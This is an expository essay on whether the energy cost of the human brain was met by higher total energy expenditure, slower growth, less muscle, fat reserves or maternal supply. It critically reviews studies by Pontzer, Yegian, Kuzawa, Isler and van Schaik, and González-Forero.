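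Monkeys and chimpanzees use an ordinary amount of energy in total, but more of it at rest and less in activity. The Hadza are above average in total, resting and activity energy use. Four farming and herding populations, from Bolivia, the Gambia and Siberia, also had total quotients of 1.40 or more, while a sample of Americans had 1.20.

An average Hadza adult in the study weighs 47.2 kg, of which 39.7 kg is not fat. The formulas give an expected total of about 1,595 kcal a day for that body at 28 °C, including 726 kcal at rest. Applying the Hadza quotients gives about 2,265 kcal in total and 1,190 at rest. A chimpanzee with the same body would use about 1,530 in total and 1,075 at rest. The human uses more than 700 kcal a day more than the chimpanzee, but only about 115 kcal of that difference is at rest.

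The brain uses energy around the clock, so its use is included in the resting figure. The human excess of 115 kcal at rest is less than the 196 kcal that the extra brain tissue needs. If these numbers are right, the human body apart from the brain uses somewhat less energy at rest than a chimpanzee's does, and a smaller gut may account for some of that saving. The numbers aren't precise enough to be sure. The resting quotient ranged from 1.57 to 1.78 across the human populations in the study, which would put the excess over a chimpanzee between 65 and 220 kcal. At the top of that range, the higher resting rate would be enough to cover the extra brain tissue without any saving elsewhere.

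### Why human BMR used to look ordinary

Aiello and Wheeler treated human BMR as average for a mammal, while Yegian and colleagues find it far above average. The two results differ mostly because they compare human BMR with different reference lines. Every row of the table below uses the standard 65-kg man's BMR of about 1,870 kcal a day. The last row assumes that a fifth of his body is fat.

| Line used for the expected rate | Expected kcal a day | Actual divided by expected |
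|---|---|---|
| Textbook line for mammals | 1,600 | 1.17 |
| Yegian and colleagues, habitat at 15 °C | 1,190 | 1.58 |
| Yegian and colleagues, habitat at 28 °C | 1,000 | 1.87 |
| The same, corrected for fat | 880 | 2.12 |

How high human BMR looks also depends on the comparison group. The human resting rate looks extremely high on the corrected lines when compared with mammals in general. But the Hadza rate is only 11% higher than that of chimpanzees, whose own resting rate is 48% above the mammal average.

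Once they corrected for the warm climates in which nearly all primates live, Yegian and colleagues also found no significant difference between the calories burned by primates and by other mammals. In 2014 Pontzer and others had reported that primates burn only half as many calories as other mammals. According to the University of Rhode Island's *URI anthropologist*, a person would have to walk an extra 45 km a day to close that gap.

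The correction is reasonable for a tropical monkey, but the right temperature for people is less clear. Yegian and colleagues assigned 28 °C, the average where the Hadza live, to every human population, including Siberian herders, reasoning that clothing and fire spare people from burning extra energy in the cold. That makes sense if our metabolism evolved in the tropics and has hardly changed since. But using 15 °C for the Americans would raise their expected resting rate by 19% and so lower their quotient.

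### Does heat limit how much energy an ape can use?

To keep a steady temperature, an animal has to lose heat as fast as its metabolism produces it:

TEE = *h* × *A* × (body temperature − air temperature)

Here *A* is the body's surface area and *h* describes how easily heat passes through it. A body at 37 °C is 12 degrees warmer than air at 25 °C and 9 degrees warmer than air at 28 °C. If *h* and *A* stay the same, the body can lose only three quarters as much heat in the warmer air.

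Yegian and colleagues argue that this fixes total energy use for tropical primates. If the total can't rise, a species that uses more energy at rest has to use less for activity. Daniel Lieberman, one of the researchers, told Technology Networks that this helps explain why chimpanzees are "couch potatoes". Wild chimpanzees walk 3 to 4 km a day, whereas hunter-gatherer women average 9 km and men 15 km.

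On this account, humans escaped the limit by raising *h*. They lost their fur and have about ten times as many of the glands that produce watery sweat. They also use half as much energy per kilogram as a chimpanzee to walk the same distance, so they produce less heat. Yegian and colleagues think these traits were probably in place by 2 million years ago, about when the brain began to grow quickly. As evidence that humans escaped the limit, they point out that mammals in hotter places generally use less energy in activity, while 116 human samples from a wide range of climates show no such decline.

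However, heat can't be keeping the total quotients of all mammals close to 1. The heat equation holds for any animal with a steady temperature, and it becomes a limit only if the animal can't increase *h* or *A*. Animals change both all the time by moving into the shade, stretching out or panting. The Hadza are also in the 88th percentile of the mammals in the sample, so about one species in eight has a higher total quotient, without human sweat glands.

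A limited food supply would produce the same pattern in monkeys and chimpanzees, because an ape that can't find more to eat has to rest more if its organs use more energy. The two explanations differ in whether better cooling or better food would have allowed the human energy budget to grow. Human ancestors may well have needed both, because sweating doesn't supply calories. Yegian and colleagues acknowledge that their quotients can't directly test how humans overcame the trade-off.

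### How reliable are the ape figures?

Captive apes don't have to travel for their food, so their TEE may be lower than in the wild. According to Research Features, Pontzer replies that captive and wild primates use similar amounts of energy for their size. Yegian and colleagues cite an estimate that wild chimpanzees use about 500 kJ (120 kcal) a day more moving around than captive ones, which would raise the activity quotient from 0.49 to 0.58. Even if wild chimpanzees were 50% more active than captive ones, the quotient would be only 0.74. With 120 kcal added, the chimpanzee's daily total is still more than 600 kcal below the Hadza's.

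A more serious problem is that the two main studies aren't independent. Yegian and colleagues took their chimpanzee figures from the 27 animals in Pontzer's 2016 study, including adult resting rates that were estimated from the line fitted to the 1930s juveniles. The Hadza resting rate was also estimated, using an equation based on body size. The 11% difference at rest is therefore between two estimates, and no one measured resting metabolism in either the chimpanzee or the Hadza adults.

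The monkeys' activity quotient is also indirect. Few monkey species have had both their resting and total energy use measured, so Yegian and colleagues calculated the quotient from the average total of 8 species and the average resting rate of 11. The result depends on the temperature used in their formulas, which give the published 0.62 at 28 °C but 0.73 at 15 °C, the temperature stated in the paper. The trade-off appears at both temperatures but is weaker at 15 °C.

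More measurements of primate energy use would help. *The energy allocation trade-offs underlying life history traits in hypometabolic strepsirhines* counted only 18 primate species in which adults had been measured with doubly labelled water, treating chimpanzees and bonobos as one species.

### Is the human total itself constrained?

The Hadza are far more active than Americans or Europeans, but in 2012 Pontzer and colleagues reported that 30 Hadza adults had about the same total energy expenditure (TEE) as Westerners after adjustment for fat-free mass. *Constrained total energy expenditure and metabolic adaptation to physical activity* (Pontzer, Durazo-Arvizu and colleagues, 2016) reported that TEE levelled off among the most active people. Pontzer concluded that the body keeps TEE roughly constant by using less energy for other things when activity increases.

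Virginia Tech's *Physical activity increases total daily energy use, study shows* (2025) compares this constrained model to a fixed salary, where spending more on one thing leaves less for another, and the traditional additive model to working on commission, where the total can rise.

Yegian and colleagues' 2024 results conflict with the constrained model, because their total quotient is 1.42 for the Hadza and only 1.20 for Americans. McGrosky, Luke and colleagues found the opposite in 4,213 adults from 34 populations (*Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum*, 2025). After adjustment for body size, the Hadza had the same TEE as the American and Norwegian groups. Adjusted TEE fell by about 6% from the least to the most economically developed populations, and energy use in activity did not change detectably.

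Much of the conflict seems to come from how each team treats fat. McGrosky and colleagues fitted their lines to human data and included fat-free mass and fat as separate variables. Yegian and colleagues used lines fitted to mammals and calculated the expected energy for activity from total body mass. The Americans in their sample averaged 25 kg of fat, so the formula includes a lot of energy for moving it, and an inactive person uses much less than the formula predicts. Calculating the expected energy from fat-free mass throughout, using each group's average body, gives quotients of roughly 1.49 for the Hadza and 1.36 for the Americans, which cuts the gap from 18% to about 9%.

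Yegian and colleagues have a good reason to count the fat, since carrying it takes energy. But the 2024 comparison can't rule out compensation among the Hadza. The constrained model predicts that very active people use less energy at rest, and an equation that estimates resting energy from body size would miss that reduction.

### Experiments on exercise

Comparisons within one population have produced conflicting results. Careau, Halsey and Pontzer (2021), in *Energy compensation and adiposity in humans*, found that people who used more energy in activity used less at rest, enough to offset about 28% of the extra activity. But Gonzalez, Batterham and colleagues, in *Perspective*, criticised the methods behind much of the evidence that total energy use is constrained. One problem is that researchers usually calculate activity energy by subtracting resting energy from the total. If they overestimate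 someone's resting energy by 100 kcal, they underestimate that person's activity energy by the same amount. Such errors alone will make people with high resting rates appear less active.

Howard, Prado-Nóvoa and colleagues (2025), in *Physical activity is directly associated with total energy expenditure*, avoided this by measuring activity with motion sensors. Among 75 people, including runners, TEE rose linearly with activity and did not level off. The most active people also showed no sign of saving energy on immune, reproductive or thyroid function.

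The strongest recent case for constraint is Pontzer and Trexler's (2026) review of experiments, *The evidence for constrained total energy expenditure in humans and other animals*. It found that when people took up aerobic exercise, their TEE rose only about 30% as much as the additive model predicts. The increase was even smaller in people who were also dieting. In animal experiments, which often restrict food, TEE hardly rose. Lower resting metabolism explained only part of the shortfall.

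Yegian, Pachus and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal and cross-sectional evidence that daily resting and activity energy expenditures*, replied that people who start exercising may simply sit more for the rest of the day. That would reduce TEE without any change in metabolism. (They describe the review as finding about 30% compensation. A rise of only 30% means that about 70% of the expected increase was missing.)

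In the first of the paper's own two tests, 12 adults spent ten days being active and ten days avoiding activity, about two months apart. In the active period, they used roughly 250 kcal a day more in activity, and their TEE was 272 kcal a day higher. Their measured resting energy was 1,894 kcal a day, against 1,870 in the inactive period. These results fit the additive model, but the experiment was too small to rule out compensation of 28%. That would lower resting energy by only about 70 kcal a day, and the published *p* value implies a 95% range for the change of roughly −90 to +135 kcal.

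The second test, on 268 adults, is more convincing. Each extra kilocalorie spent on activity was associated with a change of −0.012 ± 0.045 kcal at rest, whereas compensation of 28% would have produced a change of −0.28. The kind of error Gonzalez and colleagues warn about would have biased the result towards compensation, but it was still close to zero.

The evidence on resting metabolism in well-fed people therefore favors the additive model. People probably compensate by moving less, and they may also compensate at rest when food is short, just as organs seemed to compete in the Asiatic toads when food was limited. Early humans were presumably short of food more often than volunteers in Boston or Louisiana, so the results from animals on limited food may be more relevant to evolution.

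### What a constrained budget would mean for the brain

Even a strict version of Pontzer's model allows total energy expenditure (TEE) to evolve. In this version, an individual's TEE stays within a narrow range, but that range can differ between species. Pontzer can therefore argue both that exercise adds little to a person's TEE and that humans have a higher TEE than chimpanzees. Neither model supports the assumption that the energy budget stayed fixed while the brain grew.

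The models do differ on how much extra food an ancestor needed to forage more. If activity simply adds to total energy use, an ancestor who walked an extra 5 km had to bring back at least enough food to cover the walk. If total energy use was constrained, part of the energy for the walk came from rest or maintenance, so the walk required less extra food but left less energy for the rest of the body. A forager could then have brought home surplus food but been unable to burn much more energy, and the surplus would have gone into fat or to relatives until selection raised total energy use.

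None of these measurements date the increase in TEE. *The aorta in humans and African great apes, and cardiac output* suggests a way to look for it in skeletons. The heart has to pump more blood to support a higher metabolism, and after adjustment for body mass, humans have a wider aorta where it leaves the heart than chimpanzees and gorillas do. The aorta also leaves an impression on the spine in humans and Neanderthals, but not in great apes. If humans and Neanderthals inherited this trait from their common ancestor, the larger energy budget would date back at least to that ancestor. Finding the impression on the spine of an early *Homo erectus* would be much better evidence that the budget grew along with the brain.

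## Did the energy come from slower growth, less muscle or changes in reproduction?

A larger total energy budget could have supplied a larger brain by itself, but human ancestors may also have saved energy elsewhere. In *The Expensive Brain* (2009), Isler and van Schaik proposed the expensive brain hypothesis. They argued that to support a larger brain, a species must take in more energy, use less energy on some other function such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction, or combine the two in any proportion. A smaller gut is therefore only one possible saving.

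### Predictions of the expensive brain hypothesis

If large-brained animals grow more slowly or breed less often than their relatives, that would suggest a smaller gut didn't supply all the energy for their brains. Isler and van Schaik expected the effect to depend on how developed a species' young are at birth. Mammals with well-developed newborns usually have one at a time and can't have a smaller litter, so the young of large-brained species should grow more slowly. Large-brained species with helpless newborns could have fewer per litter. *The Expensive Brain* reports both patterns. Large-brained species of both kinds also had larger newborns and fewer young per year, and the guppies bred for large brains had fewer offspring too.

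The general claim is hard to refute because it is partly arithmetic. In the formula *N* = (*B* − *R*) / *c*, if the brain grows and still uses as much energy per kilogram, *B* must rise or *R* must fall. Evidence can test only the narrower predictions about which animals save energy in which way.

The evidence for a higher energy intake is stronger than Aiello and Wheeler thought. They relied on a 1989 analysis of 174 mammal species that found no significant link between relative brain size and basal metabolic rate (BMR). *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution* (Martin and Isler, 2010) reports that an error in the brain data added 0.59 g to every rodent species, enough to more than double the recorded brain mass of a mouse. Rodents made up about 45% of the sample. *Metabolic costs of brain size evolution* (Isler and van Schaik, 2006) used better data and found that brain size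 does rise with BMR.

### Brain and body growth in children

The closest evidence for reallocation in humans comes from Kuzawa and colleagues, who compared the brain's glucose use, estimated from PET and MRI scans, with how fast children gain weight. Inform.kz, a news agency in Kazakhstan, reports that the glucose data came from 36 people.

Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) concluded that humans evolved slow childhood growth to free fuel for the brain. After birth, the brain's share of resting energy rose while weight gain slowed in proportion. The share peaked at about two thirds, at about the age when weight gain was slowest. It then fell, and growth sped up until puberty.

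The brain has almost finished growing by then, so its growth doesn't explain the peak. Simon's *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers* reports Kuzawa's explanation that young children maintain many more connections between neurons than adults do. Children lose the surplus later, as experience determines which connections survive.

Glucose uptake may overstate the childhood peak, because the brain doesn't burn all the glucose it takes up. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) cites an argument that the peak could be up to 30% lower if measured by oxygen use. That would cut the brain's share of resting energy from 66% to about 46%, which is close to an older estimate of 44% for a five-year-old and still about twice the adult share. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* disputes that children's brains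 leave an unusually large amount of glucose unburned.

### How much energy does slow growth save?

Aronoff and colleagues report that, in Kuzawa's data, glucose use by boys' brains peaks at 167 g a day, at about age five. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 3.7 kcal, so this is roughly 620 kcal a day, or 30 W. A five-year-old who gains 2 kg a year adds about 5.5 g a day. Even at a generous 5 kcal per gram of new tissue, that growth uses only 27 kcal a day. Doubling the growth rate would therefore use another 27 kcal a day, about 4% of what the brain uses.

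Most of the saving must come from maintaining a smaller body. If the brain's 620 kcal is 43.3% of a boy's daily requirement, the rest of his body uses about 810 kcal. For an 18 kg boy, that is 45 kcal per kilogram, so a body 5 kg heavier would need over 200 kcal more a day. This saving depends on growth over several years, so the growth rate at any one age is a poor measure of it. The close match between brain energy and growth rate is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that energy is transferred from growth to the brain. Such a transfer is more plausible in early infancy, when a baby may use about 125 kcal a day to gain 25 g.

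Slow growth also can't free up energy for an adult's brain, because an adult has stopped growing. It could have helped children through the years when the brain takes the largest share of their energy, but adults still needed to eat more food or use less energy elsewhere.

### What the match in timing leaves open

Many things change between birth and puberty, and any two that rise and fall at similar ages will correlate strongly. Kuzawa and colleagues also compared average curves from different groups of children. The evidence would be stronger if children whose brains use more energy than those of other children the same age also grew more slowly.

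Aronoff and colleagues looked for a similar link with body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared). They used MRI to measure blood flow to the brain, a stand-in for its energy use, in 82 people, including 42 children aged 12 or under. On average, flow peaked at 5.6 years and BMI was lowest at 4.9 years, so the timing was again similar. But among children of the same age, those with higher flow did not have lower BMI. Each extra millilitre of blood per second was associated with a BMI 0.05 higher (standard error 0.18).

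The sample was small, and BMI doesn't separate fat from muscle. The team also sedated or anaesthetised children up to age five, which can change blood flow, and the estimated peak comes just after that age. The result therefore doesn't rule out a trade-off, but only the match in timing supports one.

A trade-off would also require children's total energy use to be roughly fixed. Aronoff and colleagues cite a study that found similar totals in children from populations with very different levels of physical activity, which fits this. *A model for brain life history evolution* reproduces slow childhood growth in a simulation, because the brain's rising energy use leaves less for the body. But the model assumes that individuals must balance an energy budget, so the result shows only that the explanation is consistent.

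Children might also grow slowly because they have a lot to learn before they can feed themselves. *The Expensive Brain* objects that large-brained mammals in general don't take longer to mature. *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations* suggests that both explanations could apply, because energy a young orangutan uses for learning isn't available for growth.

### Is the mother's energy supply the limit?

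Much of a mammal's brain growth happens before weaning, using energy that the mother supplies through the placenta and then in milk. In his maternal energy hypothesis, first published in 1981, Robert Martin proposed that this supply limits how large the brain can grow, so that an adult's brain size depends on its mother's metabolism rather than its own.

Adult basal metabolic rate (BMR) is a poor predictor of brain size. Martin and Isler report that brain size varies 25-fold among mammals of the same body size, but BMR only fourfold. Marsupials have a BMR 30–35% below that of placental mammals, yet their brains are about as large on average. This may be because a mother with a low metabolic rate can still supply her young with a lot of energy by doing so for longer.

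Across 92 species, the length of pregnancy correlated strongly with the newborn's brain mass (0.71) and barely with its body mass (0.12), after allowing for the other measurements. Primate newborns have brains about twice as large as those of other newborn mammals of the same weight.

Martin and Isler tested the hypothesis more directly with an estimate of the energy a mother supplies to each offspring before birth:

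energy per offspring = length of pregnancy × BMR / litter size

After controlling for ancestry, adult body mass and newborn mass, the correlation between this estimate and adult brain size was 0.40 in 72 species with well-developed newborns. In 147 species with helpless newborns, the correlation was 0.11 and could have been due to chance. Martin and Isler point out that the brains of helpless newborns grow much of their size after birth, which the estimate doesn't cover. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only 16% of the remaining variation, and it doesn't show cause and effect. Pregnancy may be longer because a large brain takes longer to build.

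The hypothesis also provides another explanation for Aiello and Wheeler's link between large guts and small brains. Leaf-eating mammals need large guts, and there are signs that they have low metabolic rates. If so, leaf-eating mothers would supply less energy to their young, whose brains would be small even if guts and brains did not compete for energy.

### Why do humans have children so often?

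Women have children more often than other apes do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if human ancestors had saved energy on reproduction. The figures below come from *The energy allocation trade-offs underlying life history traits in hypometabolic strepsirhines*.

| Species | Newborn mass (kg) | Years of nursing | Years between births | Age at first birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 19.5 |
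| Bonobo | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Chimpanzee | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| Gorilla | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 10.2 |
| Orangutan | 2.0 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 15.7 |

Women start having children later than chimpanzees do, but they produce about 1.04 kg of newborn mass for each year between births, three times as much as chimpanzees. A human pregnancy is only 15% longer than a chimpanzee's, so a woman also builds over 50% more newborn mass per day of pregnancy. If a mother's energy supply limits brain size, human mothers must have found a way to supply more energy.

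Higher total energy use is part of the answer, and help from others probably is too. A mother who receives food, or whose weaned children do, can start another pregnancy sooner. Isler and van Schaik think such help also removed the "grey ceiling", their term for the brain size above which a population would recover from losses too slowly to avoid extinction. The ceiling exists because large-brained species usually reproduce slowly. They tentatively put it at 600–700 cm³ for apes, below the brain size of early *Homo erectus*.

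In other mammals, help with raising young can relax the limit without leading to larger brains. Some large-brained carnivores that raise their young cooperatively have more offspring than their relatives. Monkey species that receive help also reproduce faster, but they have smaller brains than species whose mothers manage alone. Isler and van Schaik attribute this to the kind of help monkeys receive, which is mostly carrying infants. Much of a monkey's brain growth happens before birth, when these helpers can't contribute. Human helpers provide food, including to pregnant and nursing women.

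The effect of help on brain size may also depend on who provides it. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022) report in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* that across mammals, larger brains are associated with care from fathers but not from other helpers. They suggest that fathers are more dependable, whereas older siblings help less when food is short or when they can breed themselves. This fits the idea that a brain needs a steady supply of energy. But people also rely on grandmothers and other relatives, so the mammal pattern may not apply to us.

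Isler and van Schaik propose that sharing began with meat. Hunters or scavengers who took a large carcass together had more than they could eat, and the surplus could feed mothers and children. Hominins ate meat early enough for this, but the evidence doesn't show who received it.

Judaš and colleagues describe a rival view from the anthropologist Barry Bogin, who thinks childhood evolved mainly because it let mothers have more children. Early weaning frees the mother for another pregnancy, while relatives help feed the older child. A child who stays small also needs less food, so a family can support several at once. On this view, the energy saved by slow growth went to siblings, and the benefits for the brain were secondary. Kuzawa's data fit either account, because both predict small, slowly growing children.

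### Less muscle

Aiello and Wheeler ruled out muscle as the source because it uses so little energy at rest. Bezerra and colleagues cite others who think muscle matters more, because its energy use can rise up to a hundredfold during exercise.

Humans have little muscle for a primate of their size, and a study of ten other primate species found that those with larger brains had less muscle. Having less muscle could therefore have freed part of the energy for a larger brain. But hunter-gatherers use more energy on physical activity than chimpanzees do, so having less muscle did not lower the total energy humans spend on moving.

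### Do brain and body compete in living people?

In the study of 70 young women described earlier, Bezerra and colleagues tried to detect competition between tissues even though differences in nutrition can hide it. They treated the volumes of the cerebrum, cerebellum and skull cavity as imperfect indicators of one unmeasured quantity, the body's investment in the brain. They did the same for lean tissue, using organ volume and limb muscle, and adjusted for height.

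They then used some of the measurements as "instruments", which predict brain investment but should be unrelated to the other influences on lean tissue. This gave the inconclusive estimate of −0.41 for the effect of brain investment on lean tissue. The estimate for fat was −0.56, but its 95% interval (−2.46 to 2.28) is too wide to be useful. A conventional model of the same data gave +0.13 (−0.52 to 0.78) for lean tissue, so even the direction of the estimated effect depends on the method.

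The instruments correct for measurement error better than for shared causes. Good nutrition in childhood could enlarge the cerebrum, the cerebellum and the liver together, and an instrument taken from the brain would not remove that influence. The researchers tested for such problems and found none, but with a sample of 70, the test had little chance of detecting them. Most of the women were students with plenty to eat, so competition might have been weak in any case.

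*A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance* looked for competition between mental and physical effort over minutes. In three sessions a week apart, 62 male student rowers at Cambridge rowed as hard as they could for three minutes, studied a list of 75 words for three minutes, or did both at once. The order varied between rowers. Doing both at once cut average power from 390 to 340 W and the number of words recalled from 29.1 to 26.3. Averaged over the rowers, power fell by 12.6% and recall by 9.7%. The difference between these two percentages was just large enough to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.043).

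The researchers suggest that brain and muscle competed for glucose and oxygen and that the body favoured the brain. The amounts of energy involved make this unlikely. Muscles turn at most about a quarter of the energy they use into work, so 50 W less rowing power means they used about 200 W less. That is roughly ten times what the whole brain uses, and memorising words changes the brain's energy use only slightly. Divided attention is a simpler explanation. In the combined session, the rowers also had to write down the words just after rowing flat out, which could have lowered recall by itself. Recall fell by a smaller percentage than power did, but this doesn't show that the body protected the brain, because the two scales aren't comparable.

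### Fat as a reserve for the brain

Mammals with larger brains tend to have less body fat, but humans have a lot of both. Fat doesn't necessarily compete with the brain for energy. It can serve as a reserve for the brain, which needs a constant supply of energy but stores almost none itself. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* adds that the body can reduce the energy supply to some other organs during starvation, but doing the same to the brain risks lasting damage.

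When food runs out, the liver turns fat into ketones, which the brain can burn in place of some of its glucose. Heldstab and colleagues estimate that ketones can supply at most 60–70% of the brain's energy needs. For an adult brain using 17 to 20 W, that is about 210 to 290 kcal a day. A kilogram of body fat stores about 7,700 kcal, enough to supply this for four or five weeks if the body used it for nothing else. The remaining 30–40% must come mainly from glucose, so fat can sustain a brain through a shortage but can't replace food indefinitely.

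A fat reserve is most useful in infancy, when the brain takes its largest share of energy and children depend entirely on others for food. Human babies are unusually fat for mammals, and their fat stores typically shrink between infancy and middle childhood, as the brain's energy use rises towards its peak. Children may be drawing on fat to feed the brain, or the brain's needs may leave less energy to store as fat. Following the same children through food shortages would help to separate these explanations. A reserve should shrink when food is short and recover afterwards, while competition from the brain should keep fat low even when food is steady.

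Isler and van Schaik suggest that efficient walking on two legs made large fat stores easier for humans to carry. Help with child care may also partly replace fat as protection against food shortages. Heldstab and colleagues report that breeding females store less fat in species where others help, especially where fathers do. Women keep large fat stores despite having help, perhaps because a shortage that affects one family often affects its helpers too.

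## Was energy what limited brain size?

Cooking, meat, a higher total energy expenditure (TEE) and help with children can explain how people fuel a large brain, but they don't show that energy was what limited the size of earlier brains. The evidence that extra neurons became more useful is at least as good as the evidence that they became easier to fuel, and the two changes are hard to separate.

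### The costs and benefits of another neuron

Suppose that having *N* neurons adds *b* × ln *N* to an animal's reproductive success and costs it *c* × *N*. The logarithm means that every doubling of *N* adds the same benefit, so each extra neuron adds less than the one before. The net benefit is

*b* ln *N* − *c* *N*

It is largest when the benefit of one more neuron, *b*/*N*, equals its cost, *c*. The best number of neurons is therefore

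*N* = *b* / *c*

Halving the cost or doubling the benefit doubles *N*. *N* could triple because the benefit tripled, the cost fell to a third, or the benefit rose by half while the cost halved. If the benefit is *b* times any function of *N*, logarithmic or not, the best size depends only on the ratio of *b* to *c*. Fossil skulls give at most a rough idea of *N*, so growth in brain size alone can't show whether the benefit or the cost changed.

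The brain's energy use provides another clue. The cost *c* combines the energy that a neuron uses, *e*, with the reproductive loss from each unit of energy, *p*, which is high when food is scarce. Since *c* = *e* × *p*, the total energy use of the best-sized brain is

*e* *N* = *b* / *p*

If neurons evolve to use half as much energy, the animal evolves twice as many and its brain uses as much energy as before. If neurons become more useful or food becomes more plentiful, the brain's total energy use rises. It almost certainly rose in human ancestors, since energy use per neuron is nearly the same in all the species measured. De Sousa and colleagues also cite estimates, based on the holes through which arteries enter the skull, that blood flow to hominin brains increased disproportionately. Neurons that used less energy therefore can't be the main explanation. The remaining possibilities are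 more useful neurons and more plentiful food, and measurements of the brain's energy use can't distinguish between them.

A fixed energy budget adds an upper limit on brain size. Suppose the best size is 60 billion neurons but the budget can run only 40 billion. Energy then limits brain size, and if the budget rises enough to run 50 billion neurons, the brain will grow to that size. If the budget can already run 80 billion, raising it to 90 billion changes nothing. Real animals rarely face such a strict limit, because they can usually run a slightly larger brain by having fewer offspring, as the large-brained guppies did. For them, the energy a larger brain uses is a disadvantage to be weighed against its benefits.

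### Varying the benefits while energy costs stay fixed

One way to separate the two sides is to hold the energy needs of brain tissue constant and ask what benefits would produce a human brain. González-Forero and Gardner did this in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), using a mathematical model of females growing from birth to adulthood. Each female divides her energy for growth among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, and better skills let her obtain more energy.

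The females use their skills in four kinds of challenge: facing nature alone (ecological), facing it with a partner (cooperative), competing against another individual, and competing with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner tried every mixture of these challenges that they could solve and looked for the one whose adults best matched living women. The best mixture was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with an observed 1.31 kg.

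These percentages are each challenge type's share of the mixture, not its contribution to brain growth. In the best-fitting mixtures, social challenges made brains smaller. A female with a skilled partner could rely on the partner's brain and invest less in her own. Competition between individuals made energy harder to obtain, which produced bodies that were too small or stopped brain growth. The mixture that best matched Neanderthals, whose brains were slightly larger than ours, had 80% ecological challenges and 20% cooperative ones.

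Human-sized brains also required that learning stay worthwhile. In the model's best matches for *Homo erectus* and earlier species, extra skill soon stopped bringing in much more energy. For later species, including ours, extra skill kept increasing energy intake for longer. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could explain the difference, because a skilled person can keep learning from what others know. But the model doesn't include culture, so this remains a guess.

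The model shows that a greater benefit could have produced a human-sized brain even if brain tissue used no less energy. Food supply may still have mattered, because skilled females in the model also obtain more energy. A larger brain therefore helps to supply the energy it uses, which a fixed energy budget would not allow. An earlier version without social challenges, *A model for brain life history evolution*, suggested that food processing alone might have been enough for substantial brain growth. Cooking illustrates why *p* and *b* are hard to separate, because it supplies energy, which lowers *p*, and rewards people who know how to do it, which raises *b*.

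The results also depend on the energy figure for brain tissue. A later paper on the model lists it as 313 megajoules per kilogram a year, or about 9.9 W per kilogram. At that rate, a 1.28-kg brain would use less than 13 W, below the lowest estimate given earlier, 15 W. At 17 to 20 W, a brain of that size would need a larger benefit to evolve, and the best mixture of challenges could differ.

In *Sizing up human brain evolution* (2018), McElreath welcomed the model because it makes exact predictions that evidence can contradict, whereas correlations between brain size and diet or group size are hard to interpret. McElreath also warned that some predictions are sensitive to details, such as how skill translates into reproductive success, and that there are few measurements of how quickly people's skills improve with age.

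The model's close match to adult brain size is weaker evidence than it looks. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that 12 of the model's 26 parameters come directly from data. The researchers chose three others, the shares of the challenges, to match adult brain and body sizes, and set another five by hand so that growth during childhood roughly matched observations. They did not fit the evolutionary path to the final size, and it matches the fossils less well. Simulated Neanderthals reach their final brain size within about 1.1 million years of starting at the size of *Homo habilis*, which is much too fast. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles, probably because the simulation changes the conditions abruptly.

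### Is the human brain a by-product?

The 2018 model calculated only the endpoint of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, also modeled the path across generations and concluded that natural selection did not act directly on brain size. In the model, females of every age have the same chance of survival, and their fertility depends only on how many mature ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) they have, so selection acts directly only on the number of these follicles.

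The simulated brain still grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg, because genetic changes that enlarge it also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. The change in brain size is, in outline,

change in brain size = (genetic covariance of brain and follicles) × (selection for follicles)

summed over the ages at which females have follicles. If the covariance is zero, brain size doesn't evolve. A difficult environment and worthwhile learning produce a positive covariance by changing how females obtain energy and grow. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the large brain a "spandrel", a biologists' term for a by-product of selection for something else.

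This result mostly follows from how the model defines fertility, and González-Forero concedes that it may be trivial in hindsight. If a brain helps its owner obtain energy, and the energy produces more follicles, most people would say that the brain evolved because it was useful. González-Forero also calculates "total selection", which counts a trait's effects through other traits. Total selection favoured larger brains at first and turned slightly against them near modern human size. The benefit *b* in the simple formula is a total benefit of this kind, so the 2024 revision changes the explanation of how a larger brain increases reproduction more than the conclusion that it does. The energy the brain uses also affects fitness through growth, and its total effect on fitness is often negative.

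The revision does show that the starting point can matter. Under the mixture of challenges that best matches modern humans, simulated lineages evolved human-sized brains if their ancestors grew large bodies, but lost their brains entirely if their ancestors were small. No real lineage would lose its brain, but the result shows that a favourable ratio of benefit to cost might not be enough for a larger brain to evolve if every small step towards it reduces fertility.

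A single run of the model now takes about four minutes instead of three days. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose running many versions and keeping those that best match the fossils and the growth of living people. Varying the energy cost of brain tissue together with the challenges would directly test whether the cost or the benefit changed.

### Did larger groups need larger brains?

Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist at Oxford, has long argued that social life made large brains useful to primates. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, published in July 2026, combines this argument with an explanation of where the energy for large brains came from. It revives an old idea that bodies grow larger first over evolution and brains catch up. Larger animals use less energy per kilogram, so a species that has grown larger may have energy to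 spare for its brain.

A 1999 study had found no such lag. Dunbar reanalysed its pairs of living primate species, using newer genetic estimates of when the two species in each pair separated. In recently separated pairs, the larger species tended to have a small brain for its body, whereas in pairs that separated longer ago, the larger species had a bigger brain than expected. Time since separation accounted for about 20% of the variation.

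Dunbar then sorted the pairs into five groups and found a much closer relationship within them, accounting for 89% of the variation. But each group consisted of pairs that lay at similar distances from a sloping line. Pairs grouped this way will tend to follow the same slope even if it has no biological meaning, so the 20% figure is the better guide to how strong the evidence is.

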